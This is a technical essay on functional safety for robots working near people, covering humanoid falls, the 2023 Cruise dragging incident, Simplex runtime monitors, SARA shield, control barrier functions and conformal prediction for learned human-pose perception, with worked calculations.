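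Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, report that current humanoids are on average 163 centimetres tall and weigh 66 kilograms. A rough calculation gives an idea of the force of a fall. If the robot topples like a stiff, uniform pole of length L, its head hits the floor at

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 m/s,

and the fall releases about 530 joules. For comparison, the arm that may touch a worker's chest at 0.58 m/s transfers about 1.6 joules, less than a three-hundredth as much. A robot whose knees fold will land more gently, but hardly three hundred times more gently. Force limiting can't help either, because gravity drives the fall and the motors have no power to yield with.

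The pole takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor from a lean of five degrees. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 metres. They would need to be about 3.6 metres away when the fall starts to be sure of staying clear, compared with 1.05 metres for the fixed arm with the fast reaction time.

The risk of falling also changes how engineers classify failures. A loose cable that cuts the power is a safe failure in the bench arm, but it is a dangerous one in a humanoid, because the 66-kilogram robot can fall on a toddler. The humanoid's protection has to keep working through the fault, which is much harder to achieve than switching everything off.

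Stopping a robot can be dangerous even when it won't fall. If an arm has trapped a hand against the rim of the bin, stopping with the brakes on keeps the hand trapped. ISO 10218 requires a way to move an arm without drive power so that other people can free someone, but in a home there may be nobody else around. The table compares four possible responses.

| Response | Suitable when | Harmful when |
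|---|---|---|
| Standstill | The robot touches nobody and can hold its posture | It is trapping a hand, tilting a full kettle or blocking a fire exit |
| Controlled sitting | The floor around it is clear | A child is behind its legs, or it is on a staircase |
| Retreat | The way back is free | Somebody's sleeve is in its gripper |
| Release of grip | It is squeezing a finger | It is holding a kettle or helping a resident to stand |

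To choose among safe states, the robot needs to know what it is holding, whom it is touching and what is behind it. At the bench, only the trigger depended on a sensor, and the response was always the same. Here the response depends on perception too, so every error described for learned models can also make a real robot choose the wrong safe state.

Even a robot with perfect perception may have no safe response. If it is losing its balance with a resident on its arm and a child behind it, each response in the table may hurt somebody. Engineers would have to decide beforehand which risk to accept, for a scene they may never have imagined. Some researchers have the robot work out a safe way to stop before it starts each movement, so that it at least doesn't have to choose during the fall.

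Bivans recommends a layer of software that assesses the situation and can slow, reroute or pause the robot before an emergency stop becomes necessary. His company has a commercial interest in such products, and he reports no tests of one. The layer would reduce emergency stops, but if it failed to prevent a fall, the robot would still need a safe way to land.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her about six metres, at up to 12 km/h, before it stopped again, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel for Cruise, published in January 2024. Firefighters had to lift the taxi to free her.

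The car's programmed safe response was to pull over. This is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case, a woman was under the car, so pulling over was the worst available choice. Staying in place would have been much better, but still not harmless, because she would have remained under the car.

Perception errors were part of the cause. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian. Exponent, the engineering firm that did the technical analysis, noted that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and checked before driving on. Perfect perception would have located the pedestrian, but the car would also have needed a rule that a person underneath it overrides the instruction to clear the lane.

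Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after such a collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 15 miles per hour, that is once every 670,000 to 6.7 million hours, which overlaps with the range for PL d. A safety function that failed this rarely because of worn parts might have met PL d. In this case no part had failed, and engineers would have been unlikely to find the problem by test driving.

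### A standard for robots that balance

Robots that can fall over don't fit well into the existing standards for industrial machines. According to the proposal submitted to ISO for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that need active control to stay upright. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need this control, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO avoided the word "humanoid" because the industry can't agree on a definition, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3.

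Franklin told a conference in Seoul that the project was approved in May 2025 and should lead to publication around May 2028. ZDNet Korea reported her remarks in February 2026, including her view that 36 months is fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part.

ISO listed the standard as a working draft in June 2025 and by June 2026 had started consulting its committee on the next version, the committee draft. A public enquiry and a final approval normally follow, so the requirements can still change. Until final approval, manufacturers of balancing robots have no finished international standard for the industrial use of their products.

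The standard covers only industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and leaves homes and hospitals to other standards. Part 1 deals only with the robot, and a separate Part 2 will cover how companies integrate robots into particular applications, much as ISO 10218 separates the arm from the cell. In a warehouse, an employer can train the staff, mark out the floor and keep young children away. The new standard may therefore solve much of the falling problem but leave the kettle problem to others.

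### The case for specialised machines

A factory could avoid many of these hazards by not buying a humanoid. In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, David Brandt argues that engineers should optimise a machine for its task rather than for its resemblance to a person, partly because of the danger of a fall and the added complexity. Brandt is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which makes collaborative arms, so he is recommending the kind of product his company sells.

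Brandt's argument about complexity is sound in principle. Where every part has to work, the reliability of the whole is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. If each joint has a 99.9% chance of getting through a year without a fault, a machine with 6 joints has a 99.4% chance, one with 30 has 97.0%, and one with 200 has 81.9%. Brandt says a typical humanoid has about 200 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. That seems high, since Bivans gives "20+", and with 30 joints the loss of reliability is much smaller. A joint failure still matters more in a humanoid than in an arm, because a failed leg joint can make the whole robot fall.

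Specialisation makes it easier to give a robot a safe state than to list its hazards. A two-armed robot on a wide, heavy wheeled base stays upright in a power cut, and it can do many of the jobs that people want humanoids for, as long as there are no stairs. But if it takes requests from residents and handles whatever it finds in the kitchen, its hazard list is as open-ended as a humanoid's.

To complete the list of hazards, the designer has to give up some of the robot's tasks as well as its legs. A hot-drinks machine pours near-boiling water without sensing where anyone's hands are. It can scald someone who reaches under the spout, but because the spout is always in the same place, the manufacturer can put a door in front of it that has to be shut before the water flows.

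## An independent safety layer around an unpredictable controller

The door on the hot-drinks machine keeps hands away from the water whichever drink the customer chooses. Engineers can try to protect people from a learned controller in a similar way. The controller may propose any movement, and a small, completely specified component allows or blocks it. An assessor then has to examine only that component, just as nobody had to read the program of a robot behind a fence. The bench has no fence, so the component has to calculate many times a second how close the arm may come to the worker.

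### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) sums it up as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates an independent safety layer with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, BubbleSort, always works, and they also have a much faster program that nobody can verify. They run the fast program in isolation and let it rearrange the items on a list, but not add, change or delete any. A checker then reads through the result once to confirm the order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, BubbleSort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program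 never works.

A robot's movements have no correct order that a checker could look for. Sha's solution is an easier check of whether the simple controller could still handle the system's state after the command. If it might not be able to, the system rejects the command. Otherwise the system accepts it, even if it is clumsy or pointless.

This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture, and it has four parts.

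| Part | What it does | At the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Capable controller | Proposes each action, with no guarantee of safety | The learned model steers the arm around the worker's hands |
| Simple controller | Brings the system to a safe state or keeps it there | A braking routine stops the arm |
| Monitor | Observes the system and the proposed action | A program compares the positions of arm and worker |
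| Switching rule | Determines which controller is in charge | The arm brakes if it might otherwise be unable to stop in time |

The monitor and its switching rule together form a runtime monitor, which checks each proposed action during operation and can replace it with a safe one.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle. This differs from having several teams write the same program and hoping that they make different mistakes. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 paper, Foo says the key to reliability is a simple core that works, rather than the degree of diversity.

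The switching rule is the hardest part to design. If it acts too late, the simple controller can no longer recover, and if it acts too early, the capable controller is hardly used. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the rule can only be as good as engineers' description of the states from which the simple controller can recover. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out that the rule must also return control to the capable controller afterwards. If the same conditions governed both switches, the arm could jerk back and forth as control alternated. Engineers can prevent this by requiring more clearance before the capable controller takes over again.

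Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems around neural networks. One balanced a rod upright on a rotating arm, and the other drove a small rover. For the rod, they could calculate the states from which the simple fallback controller would recover. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for that, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. In both experiments, the fallback controller prevented faults caused by the network.

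They ran the network and the safety functions on one chip, with software that kept the two apart. The separation matters because neural networks usually run on large general-purpose systems, where an answer can arrive late or an intruder can get in. Sha also requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always runs on time. Separating the two in software isn't enough to show this. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a Simplex arrangement alone does not establish independence, because both parts may share sensors, power, processors or memory. At the bench, if the learned controller and the monitor used the same camera model, one mislabelled glove could mislead them both.

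### SARA shield, one cycle at a time

SARA shield, developed at the Technical University of Munich, applies this idea to robot arms. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes an early version placed around a controller that had learned by trial and error. The controller chose a new goal for the arm five times a second, and the shield checked the movement 250 times a second.

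In each cycle of 4 milliseconds, the shield does the following:

1. It takes the next short step of the intended movement and appends a full stop along the same path.
2. It calculates every place that any part of the arm could occupy between now and standstill.
3. It calculates every place that any part of the person's body could reach in the same time, given the measured position and an assumed top speed.
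4. If the two regions never meet, the arm executes the step.
5. If they do meet, the arm continues with the last plan that passed the check, which ends in a stop.

The calculation in the second and third steps is called reachability analysis. It has to be fast, so the shield encloses each arm segment and body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. The capsules are slightly too large, so the check is stricter than necessary, but it is easy to compute. One check took 0.5 milliseconds on average.

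Suppose the arm is moving towards the worker's hand at 1.0 m/s and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to brake. A tracking system locates the hand to within 5 centimetres and reports its position 20 milliseconds late. During the delay, the 4-millisecond step and the braking, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s can cover 0.52 metres. The arm covers 0.15 metres, and the position error adds 0.05, so the two could collide if the hand is within about 0.72 metres. At a measured distance of 0.80 metres the arm executes the step, and at 0.70 metres it brakes. If the worker pulls the hand back while the arm is braking, a new plan may pass the check, and the arm then speeds up again before it has stopped.

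The shield uses the arm's actual path and speed, while a fixed zone has to allow for the fastest movement in any direction. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), shields of this type can let a slow arm work with a person only about 0.2 metres away, because it can stop almost at once.

### The proof and its assumptions

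The shield's safety proof works by induction, which means showing that something holds at the start and that each step preserves it. At the start, the arm is standing still. Suppose the arm begins a cycle with a verified plan that ends in standstill. If the new plan passes the check, the arm executes its first step, and the rest of that plan is the stop, which the shield has already verified. If the new plan fails, the arm continues the old one. Either way, it begins the next cycle with a verified plan, and so on for as long as it runs.

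The proof does not depend on how the controller chose the movement. Even if the controller were badly trained or produced random numbers, the arm would stop before it could touch anyone, provided several other conditions held.

Stopping must leave the robot in a safe state, which it does for an arm bolted to a bench but not for a humanoid in mid-step. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) includes this requirement in its definition of a safe equilibrium, a safe state that stays unchanged when robot and human both take their stopping actions. A motionless arm holding a kettle that is still pouring doesn't meet the definition.

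The system must also detect every person, with error and delay within known bounds. The proof further requires that no part of anyone's body approach faster than an assumed speed, which is 2.0 m/s in the 2022 paper and 1.6 m/s in the 2024 paper, both taken from ISO 13855. A worker snatching at a falling part may well move faster. At 4 m/s, the hand in the example would cover 1.3 metres before the robot arm stopped, and the proof would no longer apply.

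Finally, the arm must follow its planned path within a known error and brake as well as the engineers assumed. A worn brake would invalidate the proof, as would a computer fault that let an unchecked step through. The proof shows that the protection works if the sensors, computer and brakes work. Performance levels are still needed, because the PFH_D calculation covers how often those parts fail. A late check is easier to deal with, because the arm can treat it as failed and continue the old plan.

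### What the shield achieved

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using recorded movements of a person walking to a table and working there with a wrench. Without the shield, the arm dangerously collided with the person in about 20% of attempts to reach a random goal. The shield eliminated these collisions, and the arm still reached its goal about as often, in 65% of attempts. In roughly 10% of attempts, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which the proof doesn't rule out.

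In a second test, the person stood in the arm's direct path. The unshielded controller still collided with the person in about a quarter of attempts late in training and never learned to go around. The shielded controller learned to do so because collisions no longer cut its attempts short. The results are encouraging, but every attempt used the same recording, with small changes in position and timing.

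*Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated training tasks, notes that stopping before any contact rules out some useful work, such as handing over objects. It offers a mode that instead slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second before contact. The 2024 version of the shield goes further and permits contact as long as the arm's kinetic energy stays below a limit that depends on the body part and the shape of the tool.

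It also checks whether the arm could trap a hand against the table, because trapping does much more damage than a blow to a free hand. For a tool with a sharp edge, the limit is 0.02 joules for a trapped hand and 0.375 joules for a free one. A shield that couldn't distinguish the two would have to apply the lower limit everywhere.

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, within a robot arm's workspace. They then simulated how much of its planned movement the arm would have completed under different kinds of protection.

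| Protection (blunt tool) | Share of unprotected movement completed | Provably safe under the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 metres of the arm's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Shield that stops before any contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Shield with energy limits that treats every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
| Full SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

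The fixed zone did so badly partly because people were working close to the arm throughout. It would do much better in a factory where somebody comes by twice an hour. The arm was also switched off during the recordings, so people had no moving robot to react to. Still, a test with a real arm gave similar figures, 93.7% for the full shield and 55.9% for the one that stops before contact.

The team also drove the real arm against a force-measuring device 100 times, using four tool shapes and limits for five body parts. No force exceeded its limit. They had entered the position of the "body part" by hand, so these trials tested the energy limits and not the tracking. Allowing contact also adds the assumption that people don't push themselves into the arm hard enough to get hurt.

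### Control barrier functions

SARA shield accepts or rejects a whole step, whereas a control barrier function changes the controller's command only as much as safety requires. Both fit the general definition of shielding in *SHARP* (2021), a paper on planning robot movements around people. The paper defines shielding as a set of safe states and a way of controlling the robot that keeps it in that set even if the person does the worst thing possible.

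For a control barrier function, engineers describe the safe set with a function h(x), where x is the state of the system, such as the positions and speeds of arm and person. The function is positive in the interior of the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Every command must then satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α(h) is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. A system that starts inside the safe set and always meets this condition can't leave it.

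If the controller's command already meets the condition, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise, an optimisation program finds the nearest command that does.

Suppose the arm moves along a straight line towards a person and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. With d for the distance, h = d − 0.5. If the arm approaches at speed v and the person at speed w, then h changes at the rate −(v + w). With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes

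v ≤ 2(d − 0.5) − w.

The table shows the result when the learned controller always asks for 1.0 m/s.

| Distance | h | Speed if the person stands still | Speed if the person approaches at 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | 1.0 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 | 0.6 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 | 0.2 m/s | −0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | −0.4 m/s |

A negative speed means the arm has to back away. The factor of 2 determines how early the arm begins to slow down. With a factor of 10, the arm could continue at full speed until it was 0.6 metres from a stationary person, but would then have to brake at 10 m/s², which many arms can't do.

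The example also shows a weakness. If the person approaches at 1.6 m/s and is 0.8 metres away, the arm has to retreat at 1.0 m/s. It can't do this immediately if it was just moving forward, or at all if there is a wall behind it. No available command then meets the condition, so the guarantee is lost. Engineers need a function h that falls to zero earlier, while the arm can still respond.

### ISO limits as a barrier

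Parma and colleagues built such a function, h, from the separation rules in ISO 10218. Their controller uses the person's measured position, speed and acceleration to predict, 500 times a second, how close the person would come if the arm made a full stop now. The value of h is this distance minus a margin of 0.25 metres.

They tried the function in two controllers. One makes the smallest correction to each command. In simulation it completed 994 rounds of the picking task, the most of any method, but it reached only 63% of the points on its path and swerved into the operator's workspace. Small corrections to each command can evidently add up to a large deviation from the path. The preferred controller can also slow down along its path and may leave it only by a limited amount. It completed 789 rounds but reached 93% of the points.

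The framework's mathematics guarantees safety only as long as a suitable command exists, and Parma and colleagues' real arm sometimes couldn't reverse quickly enough to keep h above zero. They therefore go too far in concluding that the framework mathematically guarantees safety.

The reason is the prediction. Their arm needs 0.55 seconds to react and brake from 1.0 m/s. In that time, someone who was standing still when the controller made its prediction can set off at 1.6 m/s and cover 0.88 metres, far more than the margin. SARA shield would have allowed for this movement in advance, so it would have slowed the arm earlier.

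The optimisation program could also fail. It missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, and the arm then kept its previous command. At 500 cycles a second, this happens about seven times an hour. A single late cycle hardly matters, but a designer would have to show that the program won't miss many deadlines in a row, for example when several people crowd around the arm. If the program finds that no command meets all the limits, the controller brakes as hard as it can, so it still depends on a simple stop.

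### Sensors outside the robot

A ceiling camera can often detect a worker when a stack of pallets hides them from a robot's own sensors. In June 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA introduced Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware and software that includes a design for such external sensing.

A learned model finds people and vehicles in the images from several cameras, tracks them and reports events, such as someone entering a marked area. A second component checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those the model was trained on (out-of-distribution inputs). A third combines the reports from different cameras and discards those that arrive too late. A small program on a separate part of the chip, with its own power and clock, makes the final decision. It can stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off its onboard protection.

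NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift loading a trailer. Inside the trailer, the forklift's sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. The system mutes the onboard protection when the cameras show that the forklift is inside and nobody is in the loading area, and restores it when a worker steps into the area or the images deteriorate.

The small decision program fits the Simplex pattern well, but it acts on the learned model's output. If the external cameras could only add stops, the forklift's own sensors would still protect a worker the model missed. Once the system can mute those sensors, a missed worker may have no protection at all, which makes the model part of the safety function. Suppose workers enter the loading area four times an hour while the sensors are muted. If each missed entry counted as a dangerous failure, the system could miss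 no more than one entry in four million to meet the weak end of PL d.

According to NVIDIA, the testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for trailer loading. The announcement describes the design but gives no miss rates or accident figures, so it doesn't show that the design is safe.

### What the layer cannot protect against

All these methods depend on accurate data about where people are. If a tracker loses a worker behind a pallet and registers the bench as empty, SARA shield calculates correctly from the wrong input and lets the arm move at full speed. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the shield store the worker's last detected position and enlarge the region the worker could have reached since. If the worker can move at 1.6 m/s, that region extends 0.8 metres further in every direction after half a second. But this doesn't protect a worker whom the tracker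 has never detected.

In the experiments with SARA shield, a motion-tracking system provided the positions. Such systems usually rely on markers that people wear, which may be acceptable in a laboratory but is hard to enforce for every worker and visitor in a factory. Parma and colleagues used a camera whose software estimates the position of 18 points on the body, and a radar sensor to double-check where the operator was. Thumm and Althoff note that a shield can also use a light curtain, but the robot then has to move more cautiously. A light curtain detects only that something has crossed a line, so the shield has to assume that a person could be anywhere behind it.

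The layer also covers only hazards that engineers can express as limits on measurable quantities. Limits on position, speed, force and energy cover being struck or trapped by a robot, the main hazards at the bench. But a robot may stay within all these limits while pouring boiling water over a child's hand. An engineer could write a barrier function for the distance between the hand and the stream of water, but would first have to know that the robot will handle kettles, and the robot would have to recognise one that was full and hot. The same applies to the plastic bowl on the hob and every other pair of objects on the open list of hazards.

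### Should AI ever carry the safety function?

Some practitioners conclude that AI should have no part in the safety function. Michael Bearman states this position in the title of *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), though he accepts that AI can make warehouses more productive.

The rule makes sense because engineers can't completely specify a model that recognises people, and showing by testing alone that it meets PL d would take about three million failure-free hours. If the protection doesn't depend on the model, the factory can retrain the model every week without reopening the safety assessment. The rule also allows learned models that can only add stops. A camera that detects a worker leaning over the scanner's boundary could prevent an injury, and its errors would cause only delays as long as nobody reduced the other protection because of the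 camera.

The best objection is that the safety layer needs a source of information about people. In the comparison by Thumm and colleagues, the fixed zone let the arm complete 6.8% of its movement. The shield that stops the arm before any contact reached 59.2%, using the position of each part of the body as well as the arm's own path. Permitting low-energy contact raised the share to 92.6%, but this also requires knowing which part of the body the arm might hit. At a bench where nobody wears markers, cameras with learned models are the most obvious source of such detail. A rule excluding them would leave the factory with slow, blunt arms or with fixed zones that barely let the arm move while someone is working beside it, so in practice many shared tasks would be done without the robot.

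This objection shows that the rule has drawbacks, but it doesn't show that learned perception is reliable enough to do without the rule. Keeping AI out is the right default while nobody can credibly estimate how often a model misses people. A permanent ban is harder to defend, because it would exclude even a model whose measured error rate was low enough. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, call the existing certifiable methods highly conservative, and they have begun to feed learned predictions with measured error into SARA shield.

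## Learned perception inside the safety function, with measured error

Engineers can measure how often a model is wrong without specifying what a person looks like. At the bench, they could record the true positions of workers' hands and compare them with the model's output. If the error stayed below 10 centimetres in all but a small, known share of cases, they could keep the arm 10 centimetres further away and count the remaining cases as failures. The separation formula in ISO/TS 15066 already has a term for the error in a person's measured position. The hard part is showing that an error measured on old images also holds for new ones.

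### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to construct a region that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Suppose a model estimates the position of a worker's hand, and engineers test it on nine calibration images that it was not trained on. The errors are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 15 centimetres.

The engineers want a region that contains the hand at least 80% of the time. With n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate ε, they take the k-th smallest error, where

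k = (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up.

Here k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 9 centimetres. For every new image, they draw a circle with a radius of 9 centimetres around the model's estimate.

This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, its unknown error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. There is therefore an 80% probability that it is among the eight smallest, in which case it can't exceed 9 centimetres. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a network whose internal numbers nobody can interpret.

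A low miss rate requires a lot of data. For a probability of 99.99%, engineers need at least 9,999 calibration cases. With exactly that many, the circle has to be as large as the largest error among them.

The method depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. Suppose the nine images show people standing, and the factory then moves the bins to the floor, so people crouch to reach them. If crouching adds 5 centimetres to every error, only three of the nine errors are still within 9 centimetres. The circle then contains the hand only about a third of the time, and the calculation does not show this drop.

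Even with exchangeable cases, the probability is only an average. If workers crouch in 2% of approaches, a region that contains the hand 99% of the time could miss it in half of the crouching approaches and in none of the other 98%. Engineers can calibrate separately for crouching workers, but only if they realise that crouching matters. Conformal prediction therefore lets them use a measurement in place of a definition of a person, but they still have to list the conditions under which to measure.

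### From two cameras to a region around each joint

Thumm and colleagues (2026) use this method to supply SARA shield with the positions a person's body could reach. Two cameras film the person from different angles. A network locates 13 joints in each image and estimates the uncertainty of each position. The system combines the two views to calculate the joints' 3D positions. A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and predicts the next 10, up to 0.4 seconds ahead.

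They don't calibrate on the error in centimetres. For each joint and each moment, they divide it by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty:

A = ‖d‖ / √λ_max

where ‖d‖ is the distance between the predicted and the true position, and √λ_max is the standard deviation in the direction in which the model is least certain. An error of 6 centimetres with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres gives a score of 3. If the calibrated threshold is 4, a wrist in plain view with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres gets a sphere with a radius of 8 centimetres. A half-hidden wrist with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres gets one of 40. The arm can thus work close to a person whom the cameras see well and has to stay further away when the view is poor. This scaling doesn't help with an error about which the model is confident.

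Each of the 130 thresholds, one for each joint at each of the ten future moments, is set for a probability of 99.99%. The shield uses the spheres of neighbouring joints to build the capsules for its usual check. These regions replace the assumption that every part of the body might move at 2.0 m/s in any direction.

Earlier work in robotics had much weaker targets. Thumm and colleagues cite one system calibrated for a miss rate of 5% and a forecast of human movement that was supposed to contain the true pose 95% of the time but did so only 79% of the time. The forecast's guarantee applied to the model's internal representation rather than to the physical space where a robot arm could hit someone.

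### Recognising unfamiliar input

The guarantee doesn't hold for images unlike the calibration images, so the system also needs to detect such out-of-distribution input. Thumm and colleagues calculate a score from the network's gradients, which show how its output would change if its parameters changed slightly. A high score suggests that the training data did little to determine the output for that image. They set the limit on this score so that the monitor also rejects about 10% of ordinary input.

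The motion network needs 50 consecutive poses. Even with a rejection rate of 5%, the probability of at least one gap is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, so the arm would hardly move if every rejection interrupted the predictions. The system therefore fills each gap with the pose it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new motion prediction only if the last three poses came from real images. Otherwise it continues with the old prediction, which runs out after 0.4 seconds.

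Reusing predictions reduced the share of unusable pose histories from 16.6% to 12.6% compared with requiring 50 real poses, and the average position error rose by only 1.9%. The group acknowledges that the conformal guarantee doesn't cover the reused predictions.

The group tested the monitor on pictures of tigers. Given a random tiger picture and a random ordinary picture, the monitor gives the tiger the higher score 99.76% of the time. For human movements with the frames shuffled, the figure was 98.58%. Both are easy cases. A worker wearing an unfamiliar hood resembles the training images far more than a tiger does, and the hood could still cause the model to misplace a hand. In the main experiment, the monitor removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions, which made practically no difference to the result.

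### Smaller regions

The experiment used Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movements. Thumm and colleagues trained the networks on five people, calibrated them on part of the recordings of a sixth, and tested them on a seventh. For comparison, they started from the same camera-based estimate of the current pose and expanded the region around each joint at 2.0 m/s, as the speed model in ISO 13855 implies.

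| Method | Median region | Region at the 95th percentile | Simulated contacts | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 speed model | 0.686 m³ | 3.244 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, 130 thresholds | 0.090 m³ | 0.651 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one strict threshold | 0.413 m³ | 6.352 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| No conformal calibration | 0.011 m³ | 0.174 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

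With 130 thresholds, the median region was 7.6 times smaller by volume than under the speed model. Its radius only fell by about half, from about 55 to 28 centimetres, because the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius. That 27-centimetre reduction is still large for a bench where worker and arm reach into the same bin.

For the last row, the group used the network's own uncertainty without calibration, and the bound was 1.6 × 10⁻² per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 62 hours. Measuring the errors and enlarging the regions accordingly lowered the bound by a factor of about 17,000, with the same network and recordings.

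The speed model had a lower failure bound than the method with 130 thresholds, even with the same cameras and learned pose estimate. A factory could therefore use learned perception only to locate people and keep the conventional assumption about how fast they move. It would lose floor space but would no longer need to predict what people do next. The single strict threshold did even better on failures, but one in twenty of its regions was larger than 6.35 cubic metres, and an arm would have to stop whenever such a region reached its path.

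### Working through the bound

The bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ is the product of three numbers. SARA shield checks the arm's plan every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. A prediction fails if any of the 13 joints is outside its region at any of the ten moments, and the upper limit on the probability of failure is 1.30 × 10⁻². The group reduced the effective number of test cases before calculating this limit, because successive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses and so aren't independent.

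Most failed predictions would hurt nobody, because the arm is elsewhere or the person's joint is only just outside its predicted region. To find out how often a failure leads to contact, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at random positions and angles within 10 metres of a simulated arm doing a pick-and-place task. In 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements, the arm touched the person four times after the shield had approved its plan.

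Four contacts could be a lucky result, so the calculation has to allow for a higher true average. The study claims 99.999% confidence overall and divides the remaining 0.001% equally between the two probabilities, so each has a share of 5 × 10⁻⁶. If μ is the average number of contacts in so many placements, the probability of four or fewer is

e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6 + μ⁴/24).

This equals 5 × 10⁻⁶ when μ is about 21.5. The upper limit is therefore 21.5 / (2.65 × 10¹¹), or 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ contacts per failed prediction, and the full calculation is

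900,000 × 1.30 × 10⁻² × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

PL d requires less than 10⁻⁶, so the result is 5% below the limit. The product is conservative in one respect, because an error that lasts for several checks counts several times, although it can lead to only one accident.

### What the bound proves

The simulated person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, but a worker who shares a bin with the arm might be there for 30. If contacts increase in proportion, the bound rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the range of PL a, the lowest level. Exposure above about 2.4 minutes an hour would exceed the limit for PL d. More placements could tighten the bound, and if they confirmed the observed rate of four contacts in 2.65 × 10¹¹, about 13 minutes an hour would be acceptable, which is still less than the 30 minutes a worker might spend there.

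The evidence is also narrower than the number of placements suggests. All 436 failures came from recordings of one person, and the simulation replayed each failure about 600 million times in different places. This shows precisely where that person's movements would be dangerous, but gives no information about anyone else's. The 99.999% confidence accounts for chance variation within this test, but not for the possibility that a shorter, older or more hurried worker moves differently.

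The calibration allowed each joint to be outside its region in 1 of 10,000 cases, but for the test subject this happened in 1.6 of 10,000. The excess may be due to chance, or to the calibration data coming from someone else.

The group also removed all movements faster than 2.0 m/s, because the speed model assumes that there are none. This makes the comparison between the two methods fair, but it excludes cases such as a worker snatching at a falling part. A network that predicts from the last two seconds is likely to get such sudden movements wrong.

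The study also assumes that exactly one person is present the whole time. If the network finds nobody in an image, the system treats the image as out of distribution. The study leaves people entering or leaving the workspace to future work. The bound therefore limits only the error in locating the joints of someone the system has detected. It doesn't cover a second worker who crouches behind the bin while the cameras track the first, a case closer to what makes learned perception hard to specify.

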